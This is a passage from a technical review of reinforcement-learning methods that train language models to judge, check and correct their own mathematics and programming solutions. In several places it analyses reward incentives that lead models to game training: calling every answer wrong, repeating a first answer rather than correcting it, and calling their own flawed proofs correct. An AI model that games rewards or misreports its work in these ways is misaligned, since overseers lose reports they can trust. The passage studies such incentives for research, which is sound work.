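At the default share, RISE raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 24.0% to 24.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 32.5% to 33.5% for the 3-billion model and from 41.7% to 42.9% for the 7-billion model. Most of the gain in the two larger models came from AMC 2023, a small set of competition problems, where they improved by 5.0 and 4.6 points. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, the 3-billion model gained less than 0.1 points and the 7-billion model about 0.3.

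### Judging before, between or during solving

Chen and colleagues kept the number of training steps at 1,000 and varied when the model practised judging. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on mathematics and averaged solving accuracy (%) over six benchmarks:

| Schedule | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Judging only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both tasks within every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
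| 400 steps of judging, then 600 of solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Blocks of solving steps with judging phases in between | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Surprisingly, the model trained only to judge solutions ended up solving problems about as well as a model trained only to solve them. It still wrote solutions during training, because it needed something to judge, but it was never rewarded for solving a problem.

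At every model size, the model trained first on judging and then on solving had an average score between those of the judging-only and solving-only models. One would expect this if it had just received some of each kind of training, so the averages don't really support Chen and colleagues' suggestion that early judging practice gives the model a better starting point for learning to solve.

Alternating between judging and solving produced the highest average score at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, beating solving-only training by 2.5 and 1.4 points. At 3 billion, judging alone did just as well.

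Alternating between judging and solving beats mixing them within each step, by as much as 3.1 points in the largest model, but the reason is less clear. Chen and colleagues argue that solving dominates when the tasks share a step. But each update changes the model only slightly, so the two schedules should produce similar models if they contain the same amount of each task. In their main text, they give neither the ratio of the tasks in the mixed runs nor the number of solving steps between judging phases. A difference in the amount of judging could therefore explain the gap just as well as a difference in its timing.

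The amount might also explain why mixing lowered their 7-billion-parameter model's score by 1.7 points, while RISE, which also mixes within each step but without reducing the amount of solving, gained 1.2 points.

### Why judging alone helped in one study and hurt in another

Ruan and colleagues found that training on critiques alone left their model slightly worse than before, which seems to contradict the judging-only result in mathematics, but the conflict is narrower than the averages suggest. The critique-only model matched the solving-only model on LiveCodeBench and did slightly better on EvalPlus and the full BigCodeBench. Its average fell because it scored 5.4 points lower on the hard part of BigCodeBench and 2.3 points lower on Aider-Polyglot.

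Ruan and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on critiques drifts towards evaluating solutions instead of writing complete ones, which would matter most on harder tasks. In mathematics, the two activities may overlap more. If models tend to verify an answer by solving the problem again, as *S²R* reported, a reward for the right verdict often rewards a correct solution inside the critique, so practice at judging is partly practice at solving. In programming, a model can reach the right verdict by finding one input that breaks the program, without writing a new one. None of these studies tested this explanation, for example by counting how many critiques contain a full solution.

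The starting models differ too. Qwen3-4B already reasons at length in its thinking mode, and solving-only training raised its average by just 0.9 points, so further training had little room to improve it and perhaps more room to make it worse. The older Qwen2.5 models probably had more room to improve, but Chen and colleagues leave the untrained models out of their main comparison. Equal scores for judging and solving practice could therefore mean that both helped a lot or that neither did.

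Their majority-voting experiment suggests that solving-only and judging-only training each help the smallest model a little. On MATH500, its majority vote was right 52.2% of the time before training, 54.2% after solving-only training and 55.2% after judging-only training. Voting already removes many stray errors, though, so the accuracy of single answers may have improved more.

Chen and colleagues also used a balanced set of the model's own solutions, while Ruan and colleagues used another model's programs, most of them probably wrong, and describe no balancing step. When most solutions are wrong, a model can take the shortcut of rejecting nearly everything, which matters more when critiques make up all of the training than when they make up a fifth. Neither group ran an experiment that changed the subject, the starting model and the solutions one at a time, which could separate these explanations.

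### Counting the responses

Judging can be cheap or ruinously expensive, depending on how many solutions the model judges. If a training step has N problems, k solutions to each and m critiques of every solution, the model must write

$$N k (1 + m)$$

responses. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, use this formula to argue that training on two separate tasks is too costly. With RISE's 1,024 problems and eight solutions to each, eight critiques of every solution would bring the total to 73,728 responses. RISE itself judges only one solution in 64 and writes far fewer:

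| Design | Solutions | Separate critiques | Total responses | Relative to solving only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 8,192 | 0 | 8,192 | 1 |
| RISE, 128 verification prompts | 8,192 | 1,024 | 9,216 | 1.125 |
| RISE, 1,024 verification prompts | 8,192 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 2 |
| Eight critiques of every solution | 8,192 | 65,536 | 73,728 | 9 |
| Solution and verdict in one response | 8,192 | 0 | 8,192 | 1 |

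These counts don't account for response length. A brief critique takes less compute to generate than a long solution, and a response that contains both takes more than a solution alone.

Comparing runs by training steps also leaves out some of the responses the model has to write. In the judging-only runs of Chen and colleagues, each step trains the model on 1,024 critiques, the same number of responses as in a solving-only step. But the model must first write 1,024 solutions to supply the 128 verification prompts, so it writes twice as many responses in all. Alternating between solving and judging avoids most of this extra generation because the judging phases reuse solutions from the solving steps before them.

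Ruan and colleagues kept the number of prompts equal, but before training they needed a 30-billion-parameter model to write the programs and a set of tests to label them.

### Solving and judging in one response

FABSVer removes the separate critiques altogether. The model writes its reasoning, its answer and then a check of the answer that ends in "correct" or "incorrect". In use, a developer who doesn't need the verdict can stop the response before the check begins. One reward covers everything:

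| Answer | Verdict on the answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.25 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

A badly formatted response also earns nothing. Pan and colleagues chose these values so that a right answer always earns more than a wrong one, but the values also affect when the model should accept its own answer. Suppose an answer has probability q of being right. Calling it correct earns q on average, and calling it incorrect earns

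$$0.5q + 0.25(1-q)$$

Calling an answer correct brings a higher average reward whenever q is above one third. For example, if an answer has a 40% chance of being right, the model receives 0.40 on average for accepting it and 0.35 for rejecting it. With a plain reward for accurate verdicts, the threshold would be one half. The FABSVer reward therefore favours some overconfidence, the fault Pan and colleagues set out to correct. Early in training, their models tended to call all their answers correct, and only later learned to reject some.

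The reward gives the model no reason to write bad solutions on purpose. An obviously wrong answer with an accurate verdict earns 0.25, while a real attempt that the model then rejects earns 0.25 + q/4.

The single reward covers both the answer and its verdict, so it can't credit them separately. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard problem are wrong and the model rejects two of them. Those two get a reward of 0.25 each and the rest get nothing, so the update reinforces the faulty working in the two along with their accurate verdicts.

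Pan and colleagues report that FABSVer took between 51% and 71% of RISE's training time. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 98 GPU-hours against 192, the 3-billion model 136 against 192, and the 7-billion model 244 against 384. If they timed RISE at its default settings, most of the saving must come from something other than putting the two tasks in one response. Removing RISE's separate critiques would cut its responses by only a ninth, and FABSVer adds a check to every solution. FABSVer also went through the training problems 16 times, against 12 in RISE's published recipe. One likely source of the saving is the algorithm, since FABSVer uses GRPO, which doesn't need PPO's value model.

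The solving scores have a similar problem. FABSVer averaged 26.6%, 33.9% and 44.1% at the three sizes, against 24.4%, 33.5% and 42.9% for RISE. But Pan and colleagues had also replaced the reference model with the current model every four passes through the data. The reference model is a frozen earlier copy, and training discourages the model from straying from it. Without these replacements, FABSVer averaged 25.6%, 33.3% and 42.6%, and beat RISE only at the smallest size. Pan and colleagues had also given the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models a head start by first fine-tuning them on 5,000 correct responses from the 7-billion model's training run.

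They justify the change of reference model with an upper limit on the average reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \le \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r}]$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. If the KL divergence stops growing, so does the limit, but this need not restrict the reward. The FABSVer reward never exceeds 1 and the last term is never negative, so once the KL divergence reaches 1, the limit no longer rules out any possible reward.

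Updating the reference model raised average solving accuracy by 1.0, 0.6 and 1.5 points. RISE's gains over solving-only training were 0.4, 1.0 and 1.2 points. A change unrelated to judging can therefore move solving scores about as much as judging practice does. Measuring what the verdicts contributed in FABSVer would require a solving-only run with the same recipe. Pan and colleagues did not report one and took their solving-only scores from Liu and colleagues.

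### A critique after every step

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a short critique after each step of its reasoning and score the step 1 or 0. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 5,056 solutions with critiques written by GPT-5, then trained it further with GRPO.

There were no labels for individual steps during reinforcement learning, so the critique reward depends only on the model's score for its final answer, which the outcome checker can confirm or contradict. The advantage from this reward applies only to critique tokens, to avoid FABSVer's credit-assignment problem. The solving reward applies to every token, because a critique can influence the next step.

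Critiques make up less than half of the text, so averaging the update over all tokens would weaken their signal. Xu and colleagues compensate by multiplying that signal by the ratio of all tokens to critique tokens. On AIME 2024, the trained model wrote about 6,016 tokens of reasoning and 2,638 of critique per response, which would make the multiplier about 3.3.

Xu and colleagues first rewarded the model only for correct answers and formatting. They then switched every 40 steps between rewarding correct answers and rewarding accurate critiques, because they expected the updates for solving and judging to conflict. They kept a small formatting reward throughout.

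Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 41.2% to 39.1% after the fine-tuning and rose to 48.4% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on solving alone could have produced this improvement, so we can't conclude from it that judging helped. Xu and colleagues trained a version without the critique reward, but they report only how well it judged.

Xu and colleagues don't report solving accuracy for the version without the critique reward, but it can be calculated from their counts of accepted and rejected answers. On AIME 2024, this version accepted 66 of its correct answers and rejected the other two, so it solved 68 of 240 attempts, or 28.3%, compared with 27.9% for the version with the critique reward. Across all five benchmarks, the averages are about 48.8% without the critique reward and 48.4% with it. The same calculation reproduces the scores that Xu and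 colleagues do report to within about 0.1 points on each benchmark. The critique reward made the model better at judging answers but apparently didn't improve its solving.

Xu and colleagues also tried using the model's scores for its own steps as an extra reward for the reasoning. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. They do not consider this a robust gain.

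The critiques make responses about 44% longer, at least on AIME 2024. A user can turn them off by changing the prompt, and the trained model then solves problems just as well, with 48.5% accuracy. Training compute is harder to reduce, and one run took about five days on 16 A100 GPUs, or roughly 1,900 GPU-hours.

### How firm the solving gains are

The solving-only baseline in Chen and colleagues looks weak in places. After 1,000 steps of solving practice, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.9% on MATH500, while Liu and colleagues measured 73.8% for the same instruction-tuned model without further training. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Chen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and Liu and colleagues at 1.0. But a lower temperature makes sampling less random and usually improves accuracy on single answers, so it is unlikely to explain the trained model's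 lower score. Differences in prompts or answer checking might explain it.

All four schedules that included judging scored between 72.9% and 74.7% on MATH500, close to the untrained model's 73.8%, so at this size judging practice may have prevented a loss rather than improved the model. But the solving-only baseline did well on AMC 2023, scoring 65.3%, far above the 50.6% that Liu and colleagues measured for the untrained model. The MATH500 results favour judging more clearly for the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 65.6% after judging alone, compared with 59.6% after solving practice and 61.0% without training.

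None of the five studies reports a repeated training run in its main text. Xu and colleagues acknowledge using a single seed, but they did measure how much a trained model's score varies when the same test is repeated. They sampled 128 responses to each problem and split them into 16 sets of eight. The standard deviation of accuracy across the sets was 2.0 points on AIME 2024 and 0.9 on AMC 2023. Those two tests alone would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points to the difference between two five-benchmark averages.

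That estimate is only a rough guide for other models, but it suggests that RISE's gain of 0.4 points at the smallest model size could easily be noise, while the gains of 1.0 and 1.2 points are less likely to be. None of these studies measured the additional variation from training with different random seeds.

Small tests can also make a minor change look large. Chen and colleagues highlight a rise from 0.8% to 4.2% on AIME 2025 when the smallest model alternated between the tasks. With 30 problems and 16 attempts at each, that means 20 correct answers out of 480 instead of four. The whole gain could come from one problem that the model went from never solving to always solving.

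None of the studies matched total compute. Ruan and colleagues matched the number of prompts, Chen and colleagues matched steps and batch size, and Liu and colleagues gave RISE 12.5% more responses than its solving-only baseline. A fairer test would have let the baseline write that many extra solutions.

The programming results are the most robust. Ruan and colleagues chose their checkpoints on LiveCodeBench v5, their headline benchmark, so their scores of 59.0% and 60.8% on it are probably a little high. But this doesn't explain the advantage over solving-only training. Without LiveCodeBench, the average gain is 1.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 for the 8-billion one, compared with 1.5 and 1.7 when it is included.

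The 4-billion-parameter model also improved on four sets of logic problems that were not used to choose the checkpoint. It averaged 52.8%, compared with 48.8% after solving-only training and 46.7% before training. This gain is larger than the one on the programming tasks, but it also comes from one training run of each kind.

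## Training the model to correct a given solution

A model that judges the 828 solution to the remainder problem incorrect earns the reward even if it hasn't found the mistake. In a correction task, the model is given the problem and the solution and has to produce a corrected version, so it should find the mistake, fix it and carry the change through to a new answer. The outcome checker scores that answer like any other attempt. The developer doesn't need to label the original solution, and lucky guesses are as rare as when the model solves a problem from scratch.

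The reward still doesn't prove that the model found the mistake. The model could ignore the given solution, solve the problem from scratch and get the same reward. If the given solution is already right, the model can get the reward by copying it.

### Four possible outcomes

A second attempt can turn a wrong answer right, turn a right answer wrong, keep a right answer or stay wrong. Only the first two change accuracy. Suppose a model repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. On 100 problems, the result depends on how many it got right at first:

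| Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Stay right | Stay wrong | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 4 | 36 | 48 | 48 |
| 60 | 8 | 6 | 54 | 32 | 62 |
| 80 | 4 | 8 | 72 | 16 | 76 |

With repair rate f and spoiling rate b, the gain disappears at a starting accuracy of

$$p = \frac{f}{f+b} = \frac{0.2}{0.2+0.1} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Below two thirds a second attempt helps this model, and above it the second attempt does harm.

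The net gain from revision is very different when something other than the model decides which answers to revise. *ReflectEvo* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares each first answer with the reference and sends back only the wrong ones, so revision can't make a right answer wrong. Under this rule, Llama-3-8B rose from 28.4% to 44.0% on a set of basic programming problems by retrying its failures, with no extra training and no written reflection. In ordinary use nobody has the reference answer, so the model must also decide whether to change anything.

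### The second attempt that changes nothing

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, studied that harder case at Google DeepMind. Their models answered a problem, received a fixed instruction saying that the solution might contain an error, and answered again. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics, all as percentages of the whole test set:

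| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, with pairs of right solutions added | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The untrained model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 15.8% of all problems, or 30% of those it had first got right. This may be partly because the instruction hinted at an error, since the same model did this on only 4.2% of problems with Self-Refine, a different prompting method. Fine-tuning on pairs of solutions made such changes less frequent. But when the researchers added pairs in which both solutions were right, to teach the model to leave good answers alone, it stopped changing its answers at all.

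Reinforcement learning led to much the same behaviour. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the second attempt, both attempts improved but the difference between them did not, and the model soon rarely changed its answer. They point out that the model can do equally well on the training problems by learning to improve its first answer or by learning to give its best answer at once and then repeat it.

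Repeating the first answer is also much easier to learn than correcting it. The untrained model could have raised its second-attempt accuracy from 41.4% to 52.6% just by copying its first answer. Once the model usually copies, it produces few successful corrections for training to reinforce.

SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), their remedy, has two stages. In the first, the reward depends on the second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the untrained model would have written. Copying can then do no better than the untrained model's first-attempt accuracy, and any further reward has to come from repairs. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, r₁ and r₂, and the second also earns a bonus:

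$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

If α is 2, the second attempt gets a reward of 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for staying wrong and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

With the bonus, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 over both attempts, while two right answers earn 2. If the update credits the first attempt with rewards from the second, any α above 1 could favour getting the first answer wrong. The results show no sign of this, as first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus. Second-attempt accuracy was 64.4% with it and 62.6% without. Skipping the first stage lowered second-attempt accuracy more than removing the bonus did, to 61.4%.

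In mathematics, the model's second attempt was 11.2 points less accurate than its first before SCoRe training and 4.4 points more accurate afterward. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers, so the model mostly learned when to leave its answer alone. Correction improved more in programming. On the HumanEval benchmark, the share of all problems where Gemini 1.0 Pro corrected a wrong answer rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share where it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

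All of this concerns a second attempt that the model makes because an instruction asks for one.

### Revising only after a verdict

In PAG, a method by Jiang and colleagues, the model makes a second attempt only when it judges its first answer wrong. The model earns rewards for correct attempts and accurate verdicts, and a revised attempt also gets the SCoRe bonus. Training needs no separate first stage. When the model had to revise every answer regardless of its verdict, it quickly went back to repeating its first answer.

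Having the model revise only the answers it rejects may help because copying the first answer then earns the correctness reward less often. After training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got 62.2% of MATH500 problems right at the first attempt. It rejected 65.8% of its wrong answers and 8.8% of its right ones, so about 30% of its answers went on to revision, and only 18% of those were right. Copying would therefore earn the reward 18% of the time, compared with 62% if the model had to revise every answer.

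The same figures show that repair is much harder than detection. The model caught errors on about 25% of all problems, yet its accuracy rose by only 3 points, to 65.2%. It repaired about 12% of the errors it caught if its revisions spoiled none of the correct answers it had wrongly rejected, and about 34% if they spoiled all of them.

PAG also has to keep the reward for a revision away from the verdict that led to it. When Jiang and colleagues let later rewards flow back, the model learned to call every answer wrong. A rough calculation shows the attraction. Suppose the first answer has probability q of being right, and the model repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. Accepting the answer earns q on average. Rejecting it earns 1 − q for the verdict plus the expected reward from the revision:

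$$(1-q) + 0.9q + 0.2(1-q) = 1.2 - 0.3q$$

If we ignore the bonus, rejecting an answer has a higher expected reward unless the model is at least 92% sure the answer is right. PAG avoids this incentive by crediting each turn only with its own reward.

*S²R* comes closer to unprompted correction, because the solution, the check and any new solution are all part of one response. The model stops when it judges its latest answer correct and tries again when it doesn't. It first learns this routine from about 3,000 to 4,600 fine-tuning examples. Each example contains up to three of the model's own wrong solutions, each followed by a check concluding that it is wrong, and ends with a correct solution. Examples for harder problems include more wrong solutions. Training ignores the text of the wrong solutions, so that the model learns to recognise and replace mistakes without learning to make them.

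Choosing how to check a solution involves the same trade-off as choosing whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checking by solving the problem again accepted 91% of right answers but caught only 57% of wrong ones. Confirmative checks, which don't solve the problem again, caught 68% of wrong answers but accepted only 83% of right ones. The fine-tuning examples use confirmative checks.

Reinforcement learning then raised the share of wrong first answers that the model corrected and lowered the share of right ones that it changed to wrong ones. One version rewarded only the final answer, and another rewarded each attempt and each verdict separately. Rewarding only the final answer worked at least as well overall, with an average accuracy of 62.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 62.0% for the other version. This reward can therefore improve how a model corrects itself within a response,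 at least after fine-tuning has taught it to check and revise its attempts.

The benefit over ordinary training is less certain. Fine-tuning alone had already raised the average from 35.6% to 59.3%, and the main comparison doesn't include a run trained only to solve the same problems from the same starting model. The checks are also unprompted only in the sense that the model needs no instruction to make them. It has learned to follow every solution with a check, whereas an ordinary reasoning model has to decide when a check is worthwhile.

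### Alternating between solving and refining

In *ThinkTwice*, Jiao, Wen and colleagues (2026) mix correction with solving throughout training. They first train the model on eight solutions to each problem, then pick one at random and train on eight attempts to refine it. Both phases use the same reward for a right answer. For refinement, they prompt the model to check each step and correct any mistakes, or to explain the solution more clearly if it finds none, without telling it whether the solution is right.

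Early in training, refinement mostly repaired errors. As first attempts improved, it mostly preserved correct answers and shortened them. The share of correct answers that it made wrong fell almost to zero on the training problems, while a model trained only to solve problems made more than five times as many wrong.

The scores after refinement are harder to interpret. On AIME problems, refinement raised the trained Qwen3-4B from 44.1% to 60.4% and the untrained model from 29.2% to 45.3%, a gain of about 16 points in both cases. These figures give the chance that at least one of four answers is right, so they partly hide the harm when refinement makes one of several correct answers wrong.

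Much of the gain may come from the extra tokens that a second turn provides. Jiao and colleagues capped solutions at 3,000 tokens, and some first attempts hit that limit before reaching an answer. In one of their examples, the model correctly set up the coordinates of an octagon but didn't finish calculating its area until the second turn. The researchers argue that refinement does more than give the model extra room, because refined versions of correct solutions became shorter during training, but this is weak evidence about the unfinished solutions.

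Each model also refined the same first solutions. The ThinkTwice model did best regardless of which model had written them, so its advantage in the second turn does not depend on having better first attempts. However, it was also the best solver on average, and a good solver can fix a solution by solving the problem again from scratch.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains solving and refining together. On a refinement benchmark that passes an answer only if it meets every item on a checklist, joint training scored 28.4% and solving-only training scored 24.3% when the model refined its work without guidance. With guidance, the scores were 57.1% and 42.8%. Joint training seems to have improved the model's use of feedback more than its ability to refine without it. For competitive programming, *RefineRL* (2026) adds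 two sets of refinement prompts to the ordinary problems. Both contain the model's own solutions, one with feedback about a failure and the other with sceptical feedback.

### What it is worth to know that an answer is wrong

If a model could judge its answers perfectly, how many of its failures could it then repair? Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, ran an experiment that bears on this. They took a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained by reinforcement learning and collected the training questions that it failed in all four attempts, 29% of the total. They then asked it to revise its solutions with one of three kinds of feedback:

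| Feedback | Valid refinements (%) | Questions refined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that the solution is incorrect | 2.09 | 7.05 |
| The same notice with the right answer | 1.98 | 6.88 |
| A step-by-step critique by a model | 36.47 | 55.37 |

The first measure is the success rate of revisions, and the second is the share of failed questions that the model corrected. Only 60% of the step-by-step critiques counted as valid, and it is unclear from the main text whether the 36.47% includes revisions that followed an invalid critique. If it excludes them, and they all failed, the rate would be closer to 22%, still about ten times the rate for a bare notice.

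A perfect judge that gave only a verdict would supply only the bare notice, which was almost useless here. However, these were the model's hardest problems, and the experiment had no group that tried again without feedback, so even the 2% may not be due to the notice. Oddly, revealing the right answer didn't help either. A model that copied the answer would presumably have scored far higher, so either this model seldom copied it or the count excluded copied answers.

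The researchers used this result to develop Critique-GRPO, a training method that first appeared in June 2025. The model refines its solutions only when every first attempt at a problem has failed, a case in which it would learn nothing from standard GRPO. The method then adds a few refined solutions to the group, preferring correct ones, and calculates each solution's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. If eight first attempts fail and one refined solution succeeds, the average is 1/9, so the refined solution gets an advantage of +0.89 and each failed attempt gets −0.11.

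The update then treats the refined solution as if the model had written it from the original question alone, without the failed attempt or the critique. It also gives extra weight to words that the model would have been unlikely to write. So the method uses correction to find good solutions, but it trains the model to produce them at the first attempt.

Training the model to correct a given solution gave an average accuracy of 47.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 42.7% for the better of two solving-only runs. Notices without a critique gave 44.6%, so the detailed critiques, which GPT-4o wrote, account for a good part of the gain. Qwen3-8B did nearly as well with its own critiques (68.1%) as with external ones (68.3%), and both beat solving-only training (64.5%).

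None of these scores measures unprompted correction. Zhang and colleagues examined the model's spontaneous self-reflection separately, on problems it could solve only after ordinary reinforcement learning, and found that self-reflection contributed very little.

### What carries over to the first attempt

Better unprompted correction should show up in the first attempt, before any instruction to check. Three of the studies compare correction training with solving-only training at that point:

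| Method and model | Solving-only: first attempt (%) | Solving-only: second turn (%) | Correction training: first attempt (%) | Correction training: second turn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.8 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 64.4 |
| PAG, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.6 | 62.4 | 62.2 | 65.2 |
| PAG, Llama 3 8B | 32.4 | 32.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 |
| PAG, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7 | 35.5 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| ThinkTwice, Qwen3-4B | 62.2 | 67.4 | 65.6 | 71.9 |
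| ThinkTwice, OLMo3-7B | 62.5 | 66.1 | 64.2 | 69.4 |

The rows use different tests, and the ThinkTwice scores again allow four answers per problem, so only comparisons within a row are very informative. In every row, correction training improves the second turn more than the first attempt. SCoRe lowers first-attempt accuracy by 1.8 points. The other five rows show gains of 0.6 to 3.4 points on the first attempt, though the largest gain shrinks to about one point when the baseline is a stronger solving-only algorithm.

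ThinkTwice appears to spend half its training steps on refinement. Its 300 steps took only 3% longer than 300 steps of solving-only training, which would hardly be possible if each step included both tasks. The model therefore became a better solver with only about half as many updates on solving.

Practice at correction may have taught these models to catch mistakes as they work, or it may just have given them another way to learn the mathematics. First-attempt accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require comparing the first candidate answer with the final one in the same chain of thought, or testing whether the model recovers from an error planted in its own reasoning. The main results of these three studies include neither test.

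## Training on proofs and open tasks that have no answer key

The verification tasks described so far take their labels from an outcome checker, which needs a reference answer or a set of tests. Many problems have neither. Suppose the earlier problem instead asked for a proof that 805 is the smallest positive multiple of 23 that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 89. The answer is now part of the question, so the checker can't judge a proof by comparing final answers. A model might write that 805 equals both 23 × 35 and 89 × 9 + 4, and conclude that it is the smallest such number. Those equations show that 805 meets both conditions, but the proof doesn't explain why no smaller multiple does.

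Proof assistants such as Lean can check a proof mechanically, but only if it is written in a formal language. If it is in ordinary language, a person or a model has to judge whether it is correct. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) start with human judgements and gradually replace them with models' judgements. They report that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and accept flawed ones, even when the flaws are obvious.

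### A verifier trained on human grades

The DeepSeek team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. One of their existing models wrote proofs and refined them over several rounds, and mathematicians graded a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap scored 0.

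They then used GRPO to train a verifier, a model that reads a problem and a proof, writes a critique listing any faults, and ends with a score. If the mathematicians' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward for a correctly formatted critique is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This has the same weakness as a reward for matching an answer key. A verifier that gives the incomplete 805 proof a score of 0 earns the full reward, even if its critique describes an arithmetic error that isn't in the proof.

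### Checking the critique as well as the verdict

To close this gap, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the critiques too. They used those grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which decides whether the faults in a critique are real and whether they justify the score. A critique gets 0 if all its alleged faults are invented and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if the faults are real but the score doesn't fit them. The new reward multiplies the two results:

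$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

For the incomplete 805 proof, with a human grade of 0, an accurate meta-verifier would produce these rewards:

| Critique | Verifier's score | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the missing argument | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the missing argument and an invented arithmetic error | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names only the invented error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
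| Finds no fault | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the meta-verifier gives full marks to a critique that missed the only fault. Under its instructions, it assesses only the faults a critique claims to find and ignores any praise, so a critique that claims no faults always passes. Only the human grade can penalise the omission.

The second check therefore addresses half of the problem of right verdicts reached for wrong reasons. It withholds the reward from a lucky rejection based on invented faults, but a lucky approval of a sound proof still earns the full reward. For the judge in the earlier example, which works out 40% of its verdicts and guesses the rest, this would cut the lucky share of rewarded critiques from 43% to about 27%. A rejection can also rest on a real but minor fault and miss a more important one of the same grade.

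The product also gives the verifier slightly more reason to keep quiet about small gaps. Suppose it suspects a minor gap in an otherwise perfect proof, and the gap is real with probability p. Naming the gap earns p on average, because a false alarm now earns nothing. Approving the proof earns 1 − p/2 on average, because overlooking a minor gap still earns half marks. Naming the gap is therefore better only if p is above two thirds. Without the second check, the threshold would be one half.

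On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The same meta-verifier supplied the reward and measured this improvement, so part of it could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from outside DeepSeek that even strong models commonly reject invalid proofs for wrong or incomplete reasons. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the errors in 888 proofs written by models. Eleven recent models averaged about 57% accuracy on invalid proofs when scored only on their verdicts. This fell by 12.3 points when their critiques also had to agree with the experts' analysis, while accuracy on valid proofs hardly changed.

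Kong and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a verifier. It caught 67.3% of invalid proofs when trained with a reward for the verdict alone, and 72.1% when the reward also covered the critique. Its accuracy on valid proofs stayed at about 66%. Their second check compares each critique with an expert's analysis of the same proof, so unlike DeepSeek's, it can penalise a critique for missing a fault. That might explain why the verdicts improved here and not at DeepSeek, but the test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is at most four or five proofs.

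Their training data had the same imbalance that affects verification tasks with answer keys. Adding difficult proofs with expert annotations raised accuracy on invalid proofs to 79.8% but lowered it on valid ones to 56.8%, because most of the added proofs were invalid. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, and added the repaired proofs that passed a check by other strong models. Accuracy on valid proofs rose to 81.4%, while accuracy on invalid ones fell by 2.8 points.

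If a critique's finding is in a form that a program can read, the second check doesn't need a model. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) trains verifiers for models that handle both images and text. The verifier marks where a fault lies, and a rule checks the location. This worked better than written explanations. Using separate training objectives for the verdict and the location also gave more accurate verification than using a joint objective.

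### Rewarding a proof and an honest account of it

With the verifier trained, Shao and colleagues used its scores as the reward for a proof generator. They found that when the generator had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

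R_Y is the verifier's score s for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and Z is its written self-assessment. The possible rewards include:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No faults, score 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | An invented fatal fault, score 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | The real minor gap, score 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | No faults, score 1 | 0.50 |
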